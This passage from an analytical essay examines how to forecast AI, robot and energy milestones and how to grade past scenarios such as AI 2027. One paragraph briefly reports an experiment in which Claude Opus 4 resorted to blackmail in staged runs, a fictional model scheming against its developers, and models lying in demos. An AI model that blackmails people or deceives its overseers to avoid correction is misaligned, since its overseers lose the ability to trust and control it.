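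Epoch AI found that its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise faster in 2024. A forecaster who uses only the years since then has too few for the error formula to apply, while one who uses the whole record averages two different rates. Farmer and Lafond's data also contain sudden changes of trend, yet their forecasts improved as they used more years, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test. That favours using the whole record unless forecasters have good reason to think the new pace will last. METR's evidence that AI now speeds up AI research is such a reason, but it comes from one company and about a year of data.

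These problems matter less for near dates. The AI milestone in the earlier worked example was projected for April 2028, 23 months away. If time horizons fluctuate around their trend as costs do, which is only an analogy, a trend based on seven yearly changes gives that date a standard deviation of about a year and a half. The milestone could then reasonably arrive in late 2026 or late 2029. The trend is still informative at that range, but much less so for 2035.

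### The price of a token and the price of a task

Cheap cognitive work also needs falling prices, and forecasters disagree about which price to follow. Altman's tenfold fall every twelve months refers to the price of using a given level of AI. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the price of a token from a model of fixed quality has dropped very fast. But customers want finished work, and a task can use far more tokens than before because newer models often write long chains of intermediate reasoning, and agents may read many files and retry failed steps. The cost of a task also includes having someone check the result.

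The example below shows how the two prices can diverge. The success rates are OpenAI's estimates for its agents in March and October on tasks of two to four hours. The other figures are invented and based on a person spending 15 minutes checking each attempt, at $60 an hour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI cost per attempt | $0.50 | $1 |
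| Checking cost per attempt | $15 | $15 |
| Attempts that succeed | 23% | 46% |
| Cost per completed task | $67 | $35 |

Tokens become ten times cheaper, but the AI cost of each attempt doubles. The completed task still costs about half as much as before, almost entirely because the agent fails less often. If the agent never failed, the task would cost $16, including $15 for checking. Even free tokens would then barely lower the cost, so the forecaster would need a trend in how much checking people consider necessary.

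Erdil's finding that AI revenue per chip stayed flat is consistent with both sides. Each chip produced more text at a lower price, and customers bought enough of it to keep revenue level. We can't tell from his figures whether they also got more finished work for their money. Token prices are easy to collect because companies publish them, but developers have sold language models by the token only since 2020. A forecaster who wanted to extrapolate the price of a completed task would first have to choose a fixed set of tasks and record each year what it costs to complete them to the same standard.

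### Which of the four links has a usable trend

The case for extrapolation is strongest for energy, because solar panels and batteries have decades of data and forecasters have tested their methods on them. Even there, the trend applies more to equipment than to delivered electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that in the years before they wrote, the other costs of a solar installation had not fallen as fast as the cost of the modules. The record for AI capability is long enough to support forecasts a few years ahead. The prices of cognitive work and robot labour don't yet have records that could support a date in the 2030s.

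Long records for household goods show slow change. If the American Abundance Index keeps rising by 0.7 percent a year, an hour's work in ten years will buy about 7 percent more of the consumer basket. At the 2.78 percent a year that Human Progress found for basic commodities, it would buy about 32 percent more of those. Neither rate comes close to producing abundance by 2035. Anyone who predicts abundance by then is assuming that developments in AI, robotics and energy will break the trend for goods, and none of the hindcasts tested whether forecasters can predict such a break.

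## How far an arrival date moves when an assumption changes

The error ranges in the previous section apply to trends that researchers had measured for years. Timelines for AI and robots also depend on inputs their writers had to guess, such as how fast robot output will grow after 2028 or what price counts as cheap. A reader can use the arrival-date formula to work out how far a wrong guess would move the date.

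### Growth rates and thresholds

In the formula T = ln(X*/X0)/g, the wait T is inversely proportional to the growth rate g. If growth is half as fast as the forecaster assumed, the wait doubles. The later dates in a timeline therefore move furthest, as they do with the pace multiplier.

A mistake about the threshold adds a fixed delay instead. Raising the threshold k-fold adds ln(k)/g to the wait, however far away the milestone was. Overestimating today's level k-fold has the same effect. Because the delay is inversely proportional to g, a vague threshold matters most when growth is slow. For a time horizon that doubles every four months, doubling the threshold adds only four months. For a robot price that falls 20 percent a year, halving the target price adds 3.1 years. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about robots can therefore predict dates years apart if they define "cheap" differently.

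Overestimating growth also shifts an arrival date more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster's central growth rate implies a ten-year wait, but she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 50 percent higher or 50 percent lower. The wait is then either 6.7 years or 20, with an average of 13.3. If she uses only her central rate, her date will be too early on average.

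### The worked example with other inputs

The table returns to the earlier example of AI, robots and solar power, and changes one input at a time.

| Milestone | Input changed | Arrival | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI does month-long tasks at 80% reliability | None (time horizon doubles every 4 months) | April 2028 | |
| | Doubling time of 89 days | October 2027 | 6 months earlier |
| | Doubling time of 207 days | August 2029 | 16 months later |
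| | Threshold of ten months' work | May 2029 | 13 months later |
| B. Cheap general-purpose robots | None | Mid-2035 | |
| | Learning rate of 10%, not 20% | Mid-2043 | 8 years later |
| | Output doubles every 18 months, not every year | Early 2039 | 3.6 years later |
| | Output doubles every 6 months | Late 2031 | 3.6 years earlier |
| | Target price of $20,000, not $10,000 | Mid-2032 | 3.1 years earlier |
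| C. Cheap solar power with storage | None | Spring 2036 | |
| | Learning rate of 10%, not 20% | Autumn 2046 | 10 years later |
| | Output doubles every 2 years, not every 3 | Early 2033 | 3 years earlier |

The doubling times come from two METR trend lines, 89 days for recent models and 207 days for a longer record. METR fitted both lines to 50 percent time horizons, but the milestone requires 80 percent reliability, so these doubling times apply only if the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same pace. Switching from one doubling time to the other moves the AI milestone, and the robot milestone with it, by less than two years.

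The learning rate affects the arrival date most. Halving it raises the number of doublings the robots need from 7.2 to 15.3, which delays them by 8.1 years. If output doubled every two years instead of every year, the delay would be 7.2 years. Forecasters also know less about the learning rate than about output growth. Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply a range of learning rates for older technologies, from transistors to wind turbines, and across that range the robots' arrival date would vary from early 2031 to about 2061.

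Changing one input at a time also understates the possible delay, because the time to arrival is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. With a learning rate of 10 percent and output that doubles every 18 months, cheap robots arrive in 2051. Adding together the delays from changing each input alone would give only 2047.

Some of these variants require implausibly high robot production. Fifteen yearly doublings from a starting total of 100,000 would mean that makers had built about four billion robots by 2043, half of them in the final year. Output would almost certainly stop doubling before then, so at a 10 percent learning rate even 2043 is probably too early. The 2031 date requires makers to build about 11 million robots in the final year, slightly more than the 5 to 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years into a boom.

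Whether robots or solar power arrives first depends on whether a changed assumption affects both. If the learning rate fell to 10 percent for both, robots would still arrive first, in 2043, followed by solar power in 2046. If it fell to 10 percent only for robots, solar power would arrive seven years before them.

### Curves that reach infinity

All these calculations assume a constant growth rate. Some forecasters expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the one before. Let the first doubling take t1 months, and let each later one take r times as long as the last, where r is less than 1. The time for n doublings is then

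t1 × (1 - r^n)/(1 - r).

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds t1/(1 - r). Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so the time horizon is infinite by the end of it.

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* gave 45 percent weight to a curve of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a median first doubling time of 4.5 months and an r of 0.9, so each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The model measures progress in effective compute rather than months, but the arithmetic is the same while effective compute grows steadily.

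The next table shows the wait from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out any further gain from AI speeding up research.

| Time horizon to reach | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 42 months | 28 months |
| One year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
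| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Raising the required horizon from a month of work to a thousand years delays the arrival date by about five years on the exponential curve, but by only 13 months on the accelerating curve. A forecaster who doesn't know which horizon an AI would need to replace programmers can therefore still get a fairly precise date, but the precision comes from her choice of curve.

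### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* timeline model. One objection was that the starting point has too little effect on the forecast. The formula for the date of the infinite horizon, t1/(1 - r), includes neither today's time horizon nor the threshold, so the date would be the same if today's AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes. With the figures in the table, that change lowers the starting level by a factor of 60 billion but delays year-long tasks by only 11 months.

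The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI starts further back on the same curve. Under this rule, halving the starting horizon delays every later date by five months, and starting from 15 nanoseconds delays every later date by about 160 years. This reasonably answers the objection about the starting point.

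The date is very sensitive to r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, and the value of r is uncertain. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months when r is 0.85, 45 months when it is 0.9 and 90 months when it is 0.95. Lifland tried to estimate r from his own coding experience by judging how much harder some increases in task length are than others. Comparing hours with weeks implied about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. If r stayed constant, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92 for the group's next model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly.

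The group has two reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, which an exponential curve never reaches. Long projects also depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a very long project may need little more skill to manage one twice as long. The first reason is good evidence that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI ever exists, but growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that AI arrives. The group acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely. The second reason concerns the near future more directly, but it rests on intuition about projects longer than any METR has tested.

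Past data can't settle the matter either. titotal argued that many different curves fit METR's record, and the group agreed. For example, another curve could start at the same growth rate as the one in the table and speed up equally fast at first, but its growth rate would then rise by the same amount every month. Over the two years before the starting date, the two curves never differ by more than 27 percent, well within METR's usual error bars of a factor of two. Yet 45 months after the starting date, the horizon is infinite on the table's curve and about 2.4 years of work on the other.

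titotal also ran the model backwards, which exposed a bug. The model estimated how much AI speeds up research at each point between the present, when the factor was about 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when Lifland's median was 8.5. Halfway there the published code gave a speed-up of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Running the code into the past gave factors below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. Correcting this bug moved the model's median date nine months later.

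The corrected model fitted past time horizons better with the accelerating curve and worse with the exponential one. The group attributes much of the good fit to luck, since it had not run this test before publishing. It also corrected a widely shared graph of the accelerating trend, which did not come from the timeline model and had its own bug.

The changes, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the AI Futures Project itself, moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The group paid each critic $500 and added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. It kept the accelerating curve and, after further thought, decided that it should have given such curves more than 45 percent weight.

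titotal was right that the published model was less solid than it looked, since its median moved by more than two years mostly because people checked the code and assumptions. The corrections didn't show that an early date was impossible, and the group still considered 2027 plausible. They do show that a forecast's stated range can leave out an important source of error, because sampling thousands of values for each input can't reveal a mistake in the equations that combine them.

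Lifland and colleagues later switched to coding uplift, partly because disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon curve can lead to vastly different dates. The switch reduces this problem. They expect uplift minus 1 to grow roughly exponentially until coding is close to full automation, so the ordinary sensitivity rules apply for most of the way. In Kokotajlo's uplift calculation, raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, would delay the date by only three and a half months. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5, as the group's adjusted reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, would bring it forward by more than six months. The growth rate is therefore more valuable to measure than the required uplift, although staff surveys are a weak way to measure it.

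### How to compare two timelines

Two forecasts with different years may not disagree. One may give a median and the other a most likely year, or one may assume no government intervention while the other allows for it. Their years are comparable only if both forecasts concern the same milestone, assume the same conditions and give the same type of estimate.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In April and May 2026, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The AI Futures Project's August medians for an Automated Coder were about two decades earlier, but the two organizations' forecasts differ in almost every respect.

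| | Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | AI Futures Project's Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Coding at the leading AI company |
| Standard | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Availability | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Inside the company |
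| Condition | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Type of estimate | Median of the experts' answers | One forecaster's median |
| Date | 2050 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo) or January 2030 (Lifland) |

Even the panel's definition varies somewhat. A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone as an AI exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, although the footnote leaves out the limit on cost.

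The median arrival year is 2050 only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If we treat the panel's median answers as one person's beliefs, which is an approximation, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. AGI would then become more likely than not in about 2057, assuming the probability rises steadily between the dates the institute reports. Under the same condition, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039, which falls to 20 percent when the condition is removed. On these figures, AI that can do nearly all office work is unlikely to be on sale by 2039, four years after Wissner-Gross and Diamandis' deadline for abundance.

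Lifland and colleagues' Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, matches AGI better than the Automated Coder does. It must be more skilled than the panel's AGI but doesn't have to be on sale, affordable or recognised by a panel. Another comparison is the group's November forecast of a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

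The November figure assumes no substantial slowdown, whereas the panel forecast what would actually happen. With the invented 30 percent chance of a slowdown used earlier, the group's range would fall to roughly 25 to 45 percent. That is still higher than the panel's 20 percent, even though the group's date is more than a decade earlier. The time needed to release the system, reduce its cost and convince the panel could explain some of the gap, but those steps would have to take more than ten years to explain all of it. The experts also answered before METR's investigation at Anthropic, so some may have changed their minds since.

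One survey question avoids most of these differences because it used METR's own measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the general public 2037. When the survey began, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach eight hours at the end of 2030, the horizon would have to double about every two years, far slower than any of the rates in the worked example.

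The experts' median forecast for the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, the starting value in the worked example. From there, the horizon would reach eight hours before the end of 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2027 even if it doubled every 207 days. The experts and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about the pace of progress over the next few months as well as about when AGI will arrive, and METR's measurements can test the near-term forecasts long before 2050.

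## How dated scenarios have scored on dates and on order

To grade a forecast against a new measurement from METR, someone has to decide how to compare the two. For a timeline with several milestones, a grader can count the dated claims that came true, compare the speed of events with the predicted speed, or compare their order with the predicted order. The same timeline can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

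### Three scores for the same timeline

Suppose a writer dates five milestones and a grader later records when each one happened. The waits in this table are invented.

| Milestone | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI drafts contracts that lawyers sign unchanged | 2 years | 2 years | 1.00 |
| B. AI completes month-long software projects | 4 years | 5 years | 0.80 |
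| C. Household robots cost under $10,000 | 6 years | 10 years | 0.60 |
| D. Solar power with storage costs half as much | 8 years | 9 years | 0.89 |
| E. A basic basket takes a tenth of household income | 10 years | 15 years | 0.67 |

The simplest score is the share of dated claims that came true. Only A arrived in the predicted year, so the score is 20 percent. If the grader allows an error of one year, B and D count as well and the score is 60 percent.

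The pace multiplier is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. It averages 0.79 here, so events moved about four fifths as fast as the writer expected. For a regularly measured quantity such as revenue, the grader can calculate the multiplier before the milestone by dividing the predicted time for the growth so far by the time it took. If the timeline had revenue doubling in 12 months and it took 16, the multiplier is 0.75.

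For order, a standard measure is Kendall's tau, which compares the milestones two at a time. If R pairs happened in the predicted order and W pairs in the opposite order, then

tau = (R - W)/(R + W).

Five milestones make ten pairs. Robots were predicted to arrive before solar power but came after it. The other nine pairs came in the predicted order, so Kendall's tau is (9 - 1)/10, or 0.8. A perfect order scores 1, a complete reversal scores -1, and random orders average 0. If every milestone had taken longer than predicted by the same factor, tau would be 1 however late they were.

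Tau doesn't measure how badly a pair went wrong. Solar power arrived one year before robots, but the score would be no lower if the gap had been four years. A high tau can also come from luck. Five milestones can arrive in 120 orders, and five of those score 0.8 or better, so a random guess does that well about 4 percent of the time. With three milestones, a random guess is perfect one time in six. The grader should also leave out pairs whose order is guaranteed by the writer's definitions.

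### Rules to fix in advance

Each of these scores depends on choices that a grader could make differently after seeing the results, such as how much credit to give a claim that is partly right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, 57 percent if partial hits earn half credit, and 67 percent if they earn full credit.

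The writer should also name the data source and say which version counts if the source revises its method. Someone other than the writer should judge the predictions. Where that isn't possible, the judge can at least state what would change each verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, gives verdicts on eight major predictions and lists the evidence that would overturn each verdict. It marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. However, the scorecard's author wrote the list two years after the essay, when much of the evidence was already available.

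A score also needs a baseline. For a benchmark, a simple one is last year's rate of improvement continued for another year. For yes-or-no claims, the baseline can be the writer's own probabilities. *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, the forecaster gave an easier task about an 80 percent chance and a harder one about 20 percent. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true. If all ten came true, that would suggest the forecaster had underestimated AI.

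Events that haven't happened yet cause the most trouble. Suppose the grader had scored the five milestones after nine and a half years, before C and E had happened. If she had averaged only the three completed milestones, she would have reported a pace of 0.90, well above the eventual 0.79, because the slowest events were missing. She could have avoided part of the error by noting that C was already too late for its multiplier to exceed 0.63. Missing events affect tau less, because the order of a pair is settled once one of its events has happened. Nine of the ten pairs would already have had a result.

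*AI 2027 Tracker*, a project by a consultant in Hamburg with no ties to the scenario's authors, shows how much the treatment of open cases matters. In April 2026 he sorted 53 predictions from *AI 2027*:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

He reports that 51 percent of the predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure is 26 percent if only confirmed predictions count as successes, and 87 percent if the grader leaves out predictions marked as emerging or untestable.

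### The pace of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

The 65 percent depends on the weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 predictions into categories, and averaging the categories gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the predictions one by one gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If those seven had kept exactly to the predicted pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category figure because they are more interested in what AI can do with computing power than in how much of it companies have. They published this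 preference along with the results, so a reader can't tell whether they chose it beforehand, but it lowered their own score.

Individual measures varied much more than the averages.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% by then, 81% by the end of 2025 | Well behind |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
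| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| 80 percent time horizon | Two different curves | Measured by METR | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Estimated, not measured | Estimated, not measured | 0.17 |

The time horizon has two scores because the graph the group originally shared did not match its model. Progress was a third slower than the curve on that graph, but slightly ahead of a typical model run in which coding was automated in March 2027. There is a good case for using the lower score, since the graph was the forecast that readers saw.

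The score of 0.17 for research speed-up is misleading in the other direction, because it reflects a mistake about the starting point in 2025 more than slow progress afterwards. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, first concluded from it that only 17 percent of the predicted speed-up had occurred. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had revised their estimate of the starting point. In an invented example, forecasters think AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast and expect a factor of 1.5 a year later. They then learn that the factor was really 1.0 at the start and is 1.25 after a year. Measured from their original estimate, it has gained 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17 percent. Measured from the true start, it has gained 0.25, or 83 percent. The mistake still matters, because it takes longer to reach a given speed-up from a lower starting point.

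Estimates of the pace of progress relative to the scenario rose during 2026. A note added to the grading in July put it nearer 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of about 70 to 90 percent. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations, which had been behind, now roughly matched it.

These multipliers can be turned into dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Without that adjustment, a pace of 75 percent gives August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that the multiplier stays constant, but it has varied. By November 2026 the group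 thought that AI's speed-up of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasters who grade their own work can also read it generously. In the scenario, by late 2025 AI in ordinary use no longer causes incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except when users deliberately prompt the behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a potential counterexample but leave the verdict open, because users had provoked some of the behaviour. They were stricter about the race between companies. In the scenario the leading company is three to nine months ahead, and they put the real lead at zero to two months.

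Outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had built its own version of the group's model and expected superhuman coders to take longer. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. That is better evidence than a self-assessment because FutureSearch had expected slower progress, although it had worked from the group's models. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, put events about one month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were for only about four months ahead, so progress was running at about 0.8 times the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone predicted for ten years away would arrive two and a half years late.

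Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reviews a survey that provides a baseline for *AI 2027*. About half of the survey's questions covered benchmarks related to AI research. Like the scenario, its respondents overestimated coding progress. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, an error of 7 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the scenario. The scenario did clearly better on revenue, coming within about a tenth of OpenAI's actual figure, while the respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by a factor of about two. The scenario predicted the right direction on nearly every measure, but many of its dates were too early.

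### Whether risks came before capabilities

The tracker's author finds that most of the predicted capabilities are arriving later than forecast, while predicted developments in safety, security and government are arriving earlier. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave comparable hacking skills to Agent-2, a fictional model of early 2027, so these skills appeared almost a year early.

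The pattern rests on only seven of the 53 predictions, three that the tracker marks as ahead and four as behind. Even if all three early ones were risks and all four late ones were capabilities, that split would happen by chance once in 35 times, and the author noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The risk and capability labels are also doubtful, because finding vulnerabilities is itself a capability. *AI 2027* treats hacking as a by-product of training in coding, which is close to how Anthropic explained Mythos's skill.

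COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an unsigned article, makes the stronger claim that alignment problems (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) are 12 to 18 months ahead of schedule. Its examples include an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 to 96 percent of runs. COAI compares this with Agent-4, a superhuman system that schemes against its developers in September 2027 of the scenario. But the blackmail took place in a staged test, and the scenario already has a weaker model lying in "rigged demos" in late 2025. Compared with those demos, the experiment was at most a few months early. COAI also considers capabilities on track or slightly ahead, whereas the tracker's author considers most of them late.

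A fairer test of order uses events with reasonably clear dates.

| Event | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | By the end of 2025 |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster | Early 2026 | Around autumn 2026 |
| The US Department of Defense contracts with it directly | Late 2026 | June 2025 |
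| AI is nearly as good as the best human hackers | Early 2027 | Spring 2026 |

Six of the ten pairs came in the predicted order, so tau is only 0.2. The defence contract accounts for three of the four errors. The department signed with OpenAI two months after the scenario appeared, well over a year earlier than predicted. Without that event, five of the remaining six pairs are in the right order and tau is 0.67.

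The list is too short to support a general conclusion, and it is biased towards disorder because two of its events were included as known exceptions to the predicted order. The remaining error, between hacking and research speed-up, is also a close call. Anthropic's reported speed-up of at least 1.5 covers all AI progress, whereas the scenario's 1.5 covers only algorithms, which make up about half of progress by its estimate. The group's assumed overall speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026 would then mean about 1.4 for algorithms, so the scenario's threshold may have been only weeks away when Mythos appeared.

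The table does show how the order can fail. A government can sign a contract before AI reaches a given benchmark score. Different measures also moved at different speeds, so a single pace multiplier can't describe them all. At a pace of 0.44, the February score for valuations, an event due after 12 months happens after 27. At a pace of 1.04, one of the scores for time horizons, an event due after 24 months happens after 23, so it comes first. *Hurtling Through 2026* gives similar evidence from another set of forecasts. By August, AI was well ahead of the forecaster's expectations in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics and video.

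Graders of *AI 2027* have published hit rates and pace estimates but not rank agreement, so the tau values above are only a rough substitute for a proper study. Such a study would include every datable event in the scenario, have someone choose the list before looking up the outcomes, and leave out pairs whose order is true by definition. Even that would test only the first link of the abundance chain. All five events used here concern AI and the companies that make it, so they can't show whether cheap robots will come before cheap energy.

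### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario can be checked over a longer period. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of that scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were completely correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely correct fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect if predictions become less accurate the further ahead they are. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (no trend behind it). Every wrong prediction was rated at least 3.

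Those ratings are a weak substitute for a baseline, because it is hard to judge how surprising something was once it has happened. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was then working on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

Two of the story's clearest date errors were events that happened earlier than it predicted. It has the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI mastering the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten points out that both happened in late 2022. The Diplomacy program benefited from playing anonymously. Kokotajlo recalls that its developers feared people would exploit it if they knew it was an AI.

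A third prediction mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026. He told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he basically missed this one, though he thinks the effect of propaganda could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. Nobody can rule that out, because he never said how to measure the effect.

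The main technical steps happened in the order Kokotajlo predicted. He expected companies to turn models that predict text into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine them into agents. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. Each step built on the one before, and predictions of order are most reliable in that situation. The export controls and the Diplomacy program didn't depend on those steps, and both came earlier in the sequence than he predicted. In the story, AI companies earn enough in 2023 to recover their training costs, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. These two events and the two early ones form six pairs, two of which are in the wrong order.

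Kokotajlo was also right about agents partly for the wrong reason. He expected companies to train them on games such as Diplomacy, but companies mainly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A correct order is therefore only modest evidence that the forecaster understood what caused that order.

Kokotajlo's record on physical production matters more for abundance. In his story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open, but the shortage actually worsened and the factories were delayed. Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo used to agree but now calls this a myth. He points out that he correctly predicted no boom in self-driving cars and underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots. Chatbot use is a poor counterexample, because opening an account doesn't require building a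 factory. Still, one error about chip factories can't establish a general bias.

### Kurzweil's two sets of marks

A forecaster's own scores can differ greatly from other people's, as they do for Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and rated 127, or 86 percent, as entirely or essentially correct.

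Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated only about two in five as true or weakly true. Both scores have weaknesses, because Kurzweil had a reputation to protect and the volunteers had to interpret sentences he had not written to be tested. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

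Many of the predictions that missed were too early. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009, but they were still typing. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation two decades later. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute chats, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. That test is easier than the one Kurzweil had in mind, but by this measure the later milestone arrived while keyboards were still in general use. Computers did become smaller, more portable and better with language, as he expected, but many of his dates were wrong, and in this case so was the order. Finding out how typical this reversal is would require comparing all of his predictions in pairs.

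### Seba on costs and on adoption

RethinkX's reviews of the forecasts made by its co-founder, Tony Seba, emphasise his early predictions that solar power, batteries and electric cars would become much cheaper. They did, and many official forecasters were far too cautious about solar, so Seba deserves credit for predicting the direction. But RethinkX is reviewing its own co-founder and can choose which forecasts to emphasise, and his forecasts of how quickly people would change their habits look much weaker.

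In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), Seba and James Arbib forecast that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. By 2026 such fleets still provided only a tiny share, and reaching 95 percent in the remaining four years would take an extraordinary acceleration. But one could argue that the ten years haven't started, because the United States has approved driverless cars place by place.

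The order was partly wrong as well. Seba and Arbib expected driverless fleets to bring about the switch to electric cars, but private buyers around the world were buying millions of electric cars a year while robotaxi fleets numbered in the thousands. A battery maker who had relied on the predicted order would have waited for demand from fleets while most of it came from private buyers.

A 2019 forecast by RethinkX shows why a grader should check causes too. It predicted that the number of cows in the United States would halve by 2030 as cheap proteins made by fermentation replaced beef and milk. The cattle herd shrank by about 9 percent between 2019 and 2026, but drought and high costs explain much of the decline, and those proteins remain a small business. A grader who checked only the direction would count the decline as progress towards the forecast.

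### Brooks's earliest dates

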